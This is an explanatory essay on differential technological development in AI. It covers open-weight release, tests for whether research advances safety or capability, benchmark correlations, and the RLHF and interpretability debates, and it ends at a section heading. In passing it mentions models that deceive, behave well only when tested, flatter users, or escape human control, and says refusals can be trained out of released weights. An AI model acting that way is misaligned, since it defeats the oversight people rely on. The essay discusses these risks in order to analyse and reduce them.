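# Differential technological development in AI: speeding safety, slowing danger, and deciding what to release openly

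## What differential development means, and what "open" means in AI

Differential technological development is the strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that risk-reducing ones come before risk-increasing ones. In artificial intelligence, it means speeding up safety research relative to capability research. Safety research mainly makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, by accident or misuse, while capability research mainly makes them able to do more. Laboratories, funders and governments can all use the strategy. Publication complicates it by making safety methods available to capability researchers too, and models available to everyone.

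The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The aim was to delay the use of dangerous technologies and hasten the use of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers". He argued that once many people share a technology, its further spread is extremely hard to prevent.

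*Existential Risks* lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies worth hastening. It argues that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that developing it early could shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He also points out that the argument fails if superintelligence helps people attacking with nanotechnology more than those defending against it. Perhaps, he suggests, people decide which technologies to call safe based on what they are worried about at the time.

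In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the idea into a general principle and applied it to machine superintelligence. The philosopher Gregor Betz maps the reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). The principle begins "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and then recommends accelerating whatever reduces such risk. If machine superintelligence could lead to human extinction by default, that favours slower development. But Betz also records an argument for starting early, which is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins sooner also has more primitive tools, so it takes longer to finish and leaves more time to prepare. People who accept the principle can therefore still disagree about whether to fund a given project.

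### The premise about timing

The strategy rests on pessimism about bans. According to *Existential Risks*, it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and at least when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Bostrom's 2014 book contains a stronger version, the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This can take a long time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, gives the example of Charles Babbage's mechanical programmable calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991 (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*).

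Bostrom argues that even if somebody will develop a technology anyway, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can affect all of these. The forum summary *Differential technological development* reproduces this reply to scientists, who often object that steering is pointless when a government proposes to cut their funding. Bostrom adds that researchers almost never raise this objection against an increase in their funding, although the logic would be the same.

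Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics. Many inventions are also known to be possible for years before someone invests in them, so people can influence the order in which they are developed.

The premise is weaker than it looks, though. Nielsen compares a ban to the lock on a front door, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology, because public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive for anyone to develop. AI fits Bostrom's conditions unevenly. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes large data centres full of specialised chips, but copying the finished model only takes some disk space.

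### How it differs from slowing down or speeding up

A general slowdown delays protective work along with everything else. If all AI research ran at half speed from tomorrow, safety methods that were going to arrive too late would still arrive too late. The important quantity for the strategy is the safety margin, the time between when adequate safety methods are ready and when the dangerous capability arrives. A negative margin becomes positive only if safety work speeds up relative to work on the dangerous capability.

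Delaying AI alone, while safety work continues, is therefore a differential measure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that this has some value even if nobody can coordinate a delay of other dangerous technologies, but only up to a point. Each additional year of safety research probably reduces AI risk by less than the year before, while each year of waiting brings some chance that somebody creates another danger, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Once a year of delay adds more risk from other technologies than it removes from AI, further delay increases the total risk.

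General acceleration has a better case than one might expect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a small model in which faster science favours defence. Large organisations hold the full stock of capabilities, which grows at a rate g each year. Small organisations lag T years behind. Let s and o stand for the proportions of capabilities that are protective and offensive. If the large organisations defend and the small ones attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

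s(1 + g)^T / o

and it rises with g. For a lag of ten years, growth of 2% multiplies the basic ratio s/o by about 1.22, and growth of 4% multiplies it by about 1.48. Now suppose that AI gives small organisations a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. The ratio becomes

s / (o[x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T])

The two multipliers shrink to about 1.10 and 1.19 when x is one half, and the growth rate has no effect when x is 1. So speed is an advantage only while the attackers lag. The model also assumes that the attackers are small, so it doesn't cover the case where a large developer fails to control its own frontier system.

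*Differential technological development* also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has a different objection to acceleration for its own sake. He argues that material progress must level off eventually. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century far more pleasant, but "in the long run all of the same things happen", only a hundred years earlier. Changing the order in which technologies arrive, however, could determine whether a catastrophe happens at all.

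Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, found Bostrom's concept too narrow because it covers only technology. They thought a good outcome also depends on solving philosophical problems, in decision theory and the theory of value, before anyone builds a superhuman machine. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it, and which includes Bostrom's strategy as a special case. Convergence Analysis, a research group that clarified these terms, suggests a still wider category, "differential progress", which also covers changes that need no new ideas, such as the adoption of democracy in a country where people already know what democracy is.

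### Four types of technology

To apply the strategy, a funder has to know how one technology affects the risks of another. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) develop a scheme for this in *Differential technology development*, which they later published in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). Their forum post announcing the work, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines four types.

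Risk-increasing technologies, such as fossil-fuel power, do gradual damage or could cause a catastrophe. In AI, Sandberg points to large language models, which will foreseeably enable new kinds of scam and disinformation as they get better at language.

Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a power plant. The counterpart in AI is alignment, the attempt to design systems whose own motivations keep them well behaved.

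Defensive technologies reduce a danger without changing its source. A vaccine has no effect on a virus stored in a weapons laboratory, but it protects people who might be exposed to it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that analyse software for vulnerabilities before an attacker can exploit them.

Substitute technologies deliver a similar benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A plausible example in AI is a model that only predicts protein shapes, used by a laboratory in place of a general-purpose agent.

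Sandbrink and colleagues build on the precedent of low-emission energy. Governments and companies spent decades advancing substitutes for fuels that they were not going to ban outright. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module drops by 20% each time the cumulative volume shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth. Deliberate effort can change the relative timing of technologies, but energy was the easier case because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity and anyone can measure their emissions. Sandberg expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

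He also gives a cautionary example of protection that came late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, adoption lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

People also sometimes disagree about which type a technology is. Nielsen recalls that some analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which sounds purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen recommends that independent and diverse judges regularly re-evaluate technologies.

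### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

Bostrom's nanotechnology example involved the date when a dangerous capability first exists and the date when many people have it. In AI, the second date depends heavily on what developers release, above all on whether they release a model's weights.

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, combines them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a prediction of what comes next. The adjustable numbers that determine the result are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are gibberish. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that followed, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly.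 It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Further training on worked examples and ratings of the model's answers teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The resulting abilities exist only in the pattern of the weights, not in code that a programmer wrote line by line.

After training, a model's weights are a set of files. Anyone with these files and suitable software and hardware can run the model without paying to train it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service or under contract.

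When something goes wrong with a closed model, its developer can correct it, cut off a customer or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page and release a corrected version, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working. People who have a copy can also remove its refusals by training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption. Sandberg recounts that algorithms and computer code were too portable for export controls to work.

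Keeping a model's weights closed may not delay the spread of its capabilities for long. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed systems in only a few months.

### The separate kinds of openness

People call a developer "open" for different reasons. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. Model weights would be a seventh kind, but he was writing before the large general-purpose models that would have given him reason to include them.

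| Open about | What outsiders get | What the developer can still keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Papers that explain algorithms and findings | The code and the weights |
| Code | The programs that train or run a model | The data and the weights |
| Data | The text, images and ratings that went into training | The training methods and the weights |
| Weights | The trained model, ready to run | The data and the training code |
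| Safety methods | Tests, training techniques and monitoring tools | The model that they protect |
| Capabilities | Results showing what a model can do | How the developer achieved them |
| Goals and plans | What the organisation intends to build, and when | All technical detail |

A developer can release almost any combination of papers, code, weights, data and safety tests. When Bostrom was writing, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published papers but only sometimes the code behind them. Today a laboratory can release a model's weights and disclose nothing about its data, or publish a test for dangerous behaviour and keep the tested model closed.

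In practice, the kinds partly depend on one another. Outsiders who have the weights can measure a model's capabilities themselves, whatever the developer reported. Code is of limited use to someone with neither the data nor the computing power to train with it.

Each kind of openness can also be partial. For weights, the main intermediate option is structured access, which lets chosen outsiders use or study a model under conditions without giving them the weights. At the most open extreme, Bostrom imagines always-on webcams in the laboratory so that strangers could follow research meetings.

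A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, sorts the information into two groups, technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). The division matters because Bostrom favours openness about goals and safety methods more than openness about code and science.

Supporters of open release want people outside the leading laboratories to be able to examine advanced models, build on them and help make them safe. Critics object that rivals, governments and militaries can use the same material in their own programmes and share nothing in return. The dispute is sharpest over weights, because releasing them gives others a working system that the developer cannot recall.

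## Sorting AI research by its effect on safety and on capability

Laboratories choosing research projects, long before they have a model to release, and funders choosing grants both have to judge whether a project will help safety more than it helps dangerous capability. They can't tell from the project's label or from the good intentions of the people who run it. For example, researchers who try to make a model more truthful will often also make it more accurate, which is what capability researchers want. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives this example and calls such spillovers from safety work to capability "capabilities externalities".

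Capability research can come to count as safety research without anyone lying, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how. Readers assume that a paper from a safety team is about safety. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators point to rising scores on safety tests. Researchers who need a grant stress whatever the funder cares about. The result, which the paper calls "safetywashing", is that improvements in capability pass for improvements in safety.

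Even people with nothing to gain disagree about which technologies are protective. When Nielsen discussed ambiguous technologies with well-informed people, many thought the answer was obvious, but they gave opposite answers. Some thought a brain-computer interface was obviously protective because it could help people keep up with advanced AI, while others thought it was obviously dangerous. Even vaccines, which look clearly protective, could let an army use a disease as a weapon after vaccinating its own side. Nielsen ends up unsure whether differential technological development is well enough defined to guide funding. Flame-retardant building materials clearly reduce risk, but the long-run effects of a new line of research are much harder to judge.

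### Two tests that can disagree

The most direct test is whether a project lengthens the safety margin. Suppose it brings adequate safety methods forward by x months and the dangerous capability forward by y months. The margin then changes by

x − y

months, and the project passes the margin test if the result is positive.

A project passes the ratio test if its ratio of safety progress to capability progress is higher than the field's average. *Dual-useness is a ratio*, a short forum post, recommends thinking in ratios because most practical safety techniques advance both safety and capability, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much they advance each.

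Suppose a project brings safety forward by 2 months and dangerous capability forward by 3, in a field where the average is 1 month of safety for every 10 months of capability. Its ratio is 2/3, almost seven times the average of 1/10, so it passes the ratio test easily. But it also shortens the safety margin by a month. If the effects add up, twelve such projects would shorten it by a year.

The choice between the two tests depends on what the researchers would otherwise do. Suppose they would do average work that brings capability forward by the same 3 months but safety by only 0.3. That work would shorten the margin by 2.7 months, so moving them to the new project preserves 1.7 months of margin. If they would otherwise work outside AI, the project shortens the margin by a month. A laboratory reassigning its own capability staff can therefore reasonably use the ratio test. A funder who draws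 new people into the field needs the margin test, because a project can have a better ratio than average work and still shorten the margin.

The ratio is also easy to misread because people often count units of research rather than months saved. Suppose the whole field produces 1 unit of safety research and 10 units of capability research each month. A project that yields 2 units of safety research and 3 of capability research then saves 2 months on safety and only 0.3 months on capability, which lengthens the margin by 1.7 months. The project would be harmful if it instead saved 2 months on safety and 3 months on capability, because the margin would shrink by a month.

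That conversion assumes that all safety research brings the finishing date closer. But some of it has to happen in order, because each step needs ideas from the step before. Suppose the longest chain of such steps will take eleven years and the dangerous capability is twelve years away, so the safety research would finish a year early. If a project completes all the other safety research but brings the capability forward by two years, the safety research will finish a year late. A field's average can be as poor as 1 to 10 in months for the same reason, because most safety projects aren't part of the longest chain and so don't change the finishing date.

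An early model by Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, limits how much knowledge about building general AI a project may produce for each unit of knowledge about making it safe. The model assumes that whether the outcome is good or bad depends on which body of research is completed first. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant called that assumption "hopefully false", since the model is of little use if people have a long time to correct a system while it develops.

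*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* asks researchers to report any spillover to general capabilities alongside their safety results, and to show that they improve the balance between safety and capabilities. It suggests that more cautious researchers avoid such spillover altogether. A funder could apply this stricter rule without estimating how many months a project would advance either one, but the rule would reject a project that advanced safety by a year and capabilities by a week.

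### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

Estimates of x and y usually start from benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks people used to track safety measured anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small model in the Qwen series scored −7.56.

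Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones 0% and reversed ones −100%. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

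In this selection from their results, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
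| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that tricks models into harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. The amount of computation used in training predicted TruthfulQA scores about as well as the capability score did, at 83.1%, so a developer could have improved on that benchmark just by training a larger model. More capable models were also better at recognising moral considerations, but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

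For calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, the result depended on the formula. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time, the score comes to

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a model gets very accurate, whatever its stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but states 80% confidence gets a much better score, 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, even though only the first model is calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure built from the first term alone had a 20.1% correlation. Better design can therefore sometimes keep a safety measure from also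 measuring capability.

The study is a limited guide to sorting projects because it compares different models, while a funder wants to know what a method does to one model. A technique could improve TruthfulQA scores on a fixed model without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often stopped holding the model fixed once a benchmark became popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a test called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety result, although the test's designers had meant it only as a comparison for their real test of bias. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

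A high correlation with capability suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve a property anyway, so safety money does more elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Higher scores on tests that track capability don't mean that risk is lower, because the larger models that earn them also contain more information that could help someone make a weapon.

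These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can go out of date quickly. The designers of ANLI, a test of logical inference, picked questions that fooled the leading models of the time, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Resistance to trick prompts could also become closely correlated with capability if developers adopt a technique that works better on stronger models, and Ren and colleagues would then move the research effort to other problems. They advise rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change, which requires only a table of scores.

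### Training on human feedback

A funder can't use benchmarks to predict how a method will affect investment or competition, and the long argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was mostly about those effects. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences. Developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers get high ratings from the second.

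Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He gives his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rated well. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge every consequence and a system might behave well until it was able to do serious damage. But most researchers he talked to thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in how it would fail. Once the basic version worked, others could study its failures and build more ambitious methods from the same parts.

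He also expected the spillover to be small, because safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed up the field, and companies would have adopted human feedback sooner or later. Without it, he argued, people would underestimate what models could do, and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He later guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he had been among the hundred people who most accelerated AI, though not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

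One commenter thought this estimate was far too low. ChatGPT had just come out, and the commenter argued that human feedback was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released well before. The commenter also argued that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in capability research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free, convenient assistant and because people hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He thought that training on well-written example conversations would have had much the same effect.

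Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter still expected the $10 billion to do more harm than a typical 2–5% increase, because it would go more directly into building general AI and each dollar would speed up AI perhaps three to five times as much as the typical AI dollar.

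There is some evidence on whether human feedback made the difference. OpenAI had two similar models, one trained on the outputs that reviewers rated highest and the other with full reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the gap between them was real but modest, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data. By contrast, the commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which an outside observer had guessed was trained with the next best method. The commenter judged the result commercially unviable. If the guess was right, human feedback was a very valuable product feature.

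Human feedback passes the margin test if it brought adequate safety methods forward by more than its share of those one to four weeks of acceleration. Nobody has measured how far it brought them forward, but Christiano's case that it made later research possible is plausible, and a few weeks is a low bar. The doubt is whether it produced the right kind of safety. According to *Dual-useness is a ratio*, it helped a lot with the alignment needed to sell a product and much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. If that is right, only a small part of the work counts towards x, while all of the acceleration counts towards y.

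People also disagree about how much a lost week matters. Christiano expects that most useful safety research will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because people can then study problems such as deception in real examples. If he is right, losing a week in 2022 did little harm. Someone who thinks that safety depends on a long chain of theoretical steps would consider a week lost early as harmful as one lost later.

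Research can make a difference even if others would eventually have done it. Another commenter suggested that if companies would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work made no difference in either direction. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner or in a different way, and that this matters a lot. The margin test depends on these differences in timing and approach.

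### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. A reliable tool would clearly be useful for safety, since it could show that a model has information that it leaves out of its answers, or that it behaves well only when it detects a test. The spillover into capabilities is harder to estimate than it was for human feedback, because it would come from discoveries that nobody can list in advance. For instance, researchers might find that large networks contain a crude general-purpose search procedure, and engineers elsewhere might work out how to strengthen it.

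Little data exists on this area, which Ren and colleagues call transparency and left out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. A funder therefore has to reason about a small chance of a large effect, and an average can be misleading in such cases.

Suppose that a project is certain to bring safety forward by 1 month and has a 5% chance of a discovery that brings dangerous capability forward by 12 months. The expected loss is 0.6 months, so the project gains 0.4 months on average and passes the margin test. If the margin was already 6 months, it becomes 7 months in 95 cases out of 100 and −5 months in the other five, so the project has introduced a 5% chance of disaster. If the margin was −0.5 months, the same project turns near-certain failure into a 95% chance of being ready in time. The decision therefore depends on both the project and the existing margin, which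 nobody knows.

Whether a tool improves safety also depends on how people use it. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagines training a model with rewards from a probe that reads its internal activity for signs of truthfulness. The commenter expects this model to score higher on the probe than a model that gives the same answers but was never trained against it. If so, the probe's readings would be poor evidence of honesty. The probe is therefore a safety tool for a laboratory that uses it only for inspections, but training on it may raise the score without making the model more honest.

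It makes more sense to classify interpretability research by project than as a field. A test for hidden knowledge in a finished model contributes directly to safety but only indirectly to capability, while an explanation of why one network design learns faster than another does the opposite.

### Whether the two can be separated at all

Some developers reject this kind of sorting. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) calls it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately. It points out that they correlate in many ways and that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. (Outside researchers also need capable models for safety work, which is one reason they want open-weight models.) If safety and capability were truly inseparable, nobody could speed up one relative to the other, and differential development in AI would be impossible.

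But the same passage says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase, which is possible only if the two can move separately. OpenAI's observation is better evidence that safety researchers need access to strong models than that every safety result makes models stronger. The correlations from 2024 also suggest that safety and capability are not completely inseparable. More capable models were no better than weaker ones at resisting trick prompts and were worse on sycophancy, so progress on those problems would have to come from something other than general capability.

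Most researchers in the field accept some spillover. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capability, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The respondents have a stake in the question because it concerns their own work. Their answers are consistent with the ratio test, since a person can accept some spillover and still reject a project with too much of it.

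The "alignment tax" is the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. If the tax is negative, the safe system costs less, and companies will adopt safety methods without a law or a promise. But the savings also give companies a reason to build and sell more powerful systems.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) bases his objection on this second effect. He assumes that a superintelligent system would make it much easier to discover and build weapons capable of killing most of humanity, which would be dangerous whether people or the system itself controlled that power. He argues that alignment makes AI systems more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which brings in money and speeds up development. Armed forces and other groups can also adapt alignment techniques for systems with fewer restrictions. Alignment research could therefore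 achieve its goals and still hasten the danger. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes much of this research as "market-supplied safety". In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users. Such embarrassments give companies a reason to pay for better behaviour, much as crashes give airlines a reason to pay for safer aircraft. The market supplies safety poorly when harm is slow or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. Nielsen compares an aligned model to a match that has been made safe. Societies control fire through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and he thinks protection from AI has to come mainly from similar defences outside the AI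 system.

Christiano's main reply is that incidental progress from a small group of safety researchers is a small part of total progress. He also thinks it is unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more. Nielsen calls Christiano's essay thoughtful but unconvincing. The evidence about ChatGPT supports Christiano on the size of the effect, since even the whole release probably sped up AI by weeks rather than years. But Nielsen expects the pattern to repeat with each new alignment technique, and a dozen repetitions could add up to several months.

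Nielsen accepts that AI systems escaping human control are a real danger and that aligning them would help, but he denies that alignment is the main task. His argument is therefore a reason to put the next researcher or dollar elsewhere, but a weak reason to abandon alignment research. If dangerous systems are coming anyway, stopping that research would remove a protection and delay them only briefly.

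The argument also applies to some safety projects much more than to others. *When is AI safety research harmful* observes that a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies isn't profitable. Visible failures keep a dangerous product off the market, so research that fixes only those failures can lead a developer to release a system sooner while it is still dangerous in other ways. Research that detects the remaining danger gives the developer a reason to wait. A funder can therefore ask whether an alignment project fixes failures that customers would have noticed anyway. Nielsen's test is whether a project makes AI companies more central and powerful or instead builds up defences and governance elsewhere in society. That test favours defensive work, but it would reject a monitoring method that only the companies could use, however much it reduced the risk.

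### How a wrong classification shows itself

Funders can recognise some sorting mistakes within a few years. If the next generation of models does just as well on a safety problem without the new method, capability growth was already solving the problem and the project did little to speed up safety. Funders can also test the old model with and without the method. A real safety method should improve its results on the safety problem and leave its general ability about the same.

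Another sign is a change in who uses the work. "Scalable oversight" began as a name for ways to supervise systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Ren and colleagues report that people increasingly used the term for step-by-step feedback that makes a model better at mathematics. When product teams adopt a method faster than safety teams do, the original estimate of its spillover into capability was probably too low.

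A failure can also persist after its supposed remedy becomes standard. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, which counts against the idea that training models to please people makes them honest. But this is weak evidence against human feedback in particular, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same trend in base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants.

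Laboratories can also be too cautious about safety research that might advance capabilities. A laboratory might shelve a useful safety project for this reason, only for a competitor to publish the same capability advance a few months later. The decision would then have delayed the advance by a few months at most, and all of the safety research would have been lost. This mistake is harder to see than too little caution, and the loss rarely gets counted, because a shelved project has no results to publish.

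Both mistakes are easier to catch if the funder writes down the expected x and y before the work starts, along with the observations that would prove them wrong. Nielsen suggests trying prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes, and studying which past technologies had effects that surprised everyone. Markets need questions with definite answers, such as "Will a leading developer use this method to train a commercial model within two years?", rather than vague ones like "Will this project make AI safer?"

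## Speeding up safety and defensive work

A project that passes the margin test still needs money, staff, computing power and somebody to use the result. Funders, laboratories and governments can supply these in several ways, all of which are still small in scale.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022. That figure counts a short workshop paper the same as a two-year project, and it leaves out work that companies don't publish. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the growth of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 of them on technical research. He added up estimates for individual organisations, so he probably missed people who do safety work elsewhere. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks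 from AI at around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on capability. That estimate excludes other safety work and is now very old.

These figures suggest that a little extra help can make a large difference to safety research. A hundred new technical researchers would enlarge a field of 600 by a sixth, while the same hundred would barely change the number of people doing capability research.

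### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Grants suit exploratory work because the funder doesn't have to know what the answer will look like. Philanthropists, governments and companies can all give them, and Sandberg points out that a protective project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders judge independently and each has a 20% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if each also has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, there is a 40% chance that at least one funds the harmful project.

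Sandberg expects money to speed up a technology most when few people have studied it, or when it has a working core that engineers can improve. He thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign. He also says that academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily", so grants can encourage safetywashing.

A prize avoids that problem because the funder pays only for results, but the results have to be measurable. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, the entries found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The contest worked as a prize because a judge can check whether a repair fixes the flaw and leaves the program running. Few alignment problems have such a test. A prize for the best score on a safety benchmark would often reward general capability,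 because many of those scores closely track it. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to do the work and win nothing.

In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, so that companies will risk developing it and building factories. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The method requires a buyer with a large budget and a specification that a supplier can meet. It could work for vaccines, protective equipment or tamper-resistant chips. It would be hard to use for a tool that detects deception in AI models, because nobody can yet specify what the tool must do. With a loose specification, the buyer would end up paying for something that meets the contract but doesn't protect anyone.

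### Computing time, early access and automated research

Safety researchers often need to run experiments on large models, and capability teams compete with them for the same chips. A developer can reserve a share of its computing power for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligent systems 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share. Outsiders had no way to check at the time. A reservation is more credible if the developer publishes how much computing time its safety teams used, or lets an auditor see the records. Governments can also reserve time for safety research on public supercomputers, where the allocation is easier to inspect, although those machines are much smaller than the ones the leading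 companies own.

Developers can also give defenders a dangerous capability before anyone else gets it. Anthropic began the largest such effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 initial partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could search their own code. Early access gives defenders a head start without slowing research. It fails if the model leaks, if the developer picks the wrong defenders, or if they can't act on what they learn before attackers get a similar model.

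The newest method is to have AI systems do the safety research themselves. Only someone with strong models and a lot of computing power can do this on a large scale, which mostly means the frontier developers. The attraction is that research labour stops being scarce. However, the same systems can do capability research too. Suppose that at today's pace safety methods need S years and the dangerous capability needs C years. If AI makes safety research a times faster and capability research b times faster, the safety margin becomes

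C/b − S/a

If safety research takes six years (S) and capability research takes four (C), the margin is −2 years. Doubling both speeds changes it to −1, so the safety methods still arrive late. The margin becomes positive only if a/b, the speedup AI gives safety research relative to capability research, is greater than S/C, which is 1.5 here. A developer can influence a/b by deciding what its systems work on.

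The need to check results may limit safety research more than capabilities research. An improvement in capability usually shows up in a test score, whereas a flawed argument that a system is safe may look just like a sound one, particularly if an untrustworthy model wrote it. If people have to check each safety result, the research can go only as fast as they can check.

### Defensive acceleration

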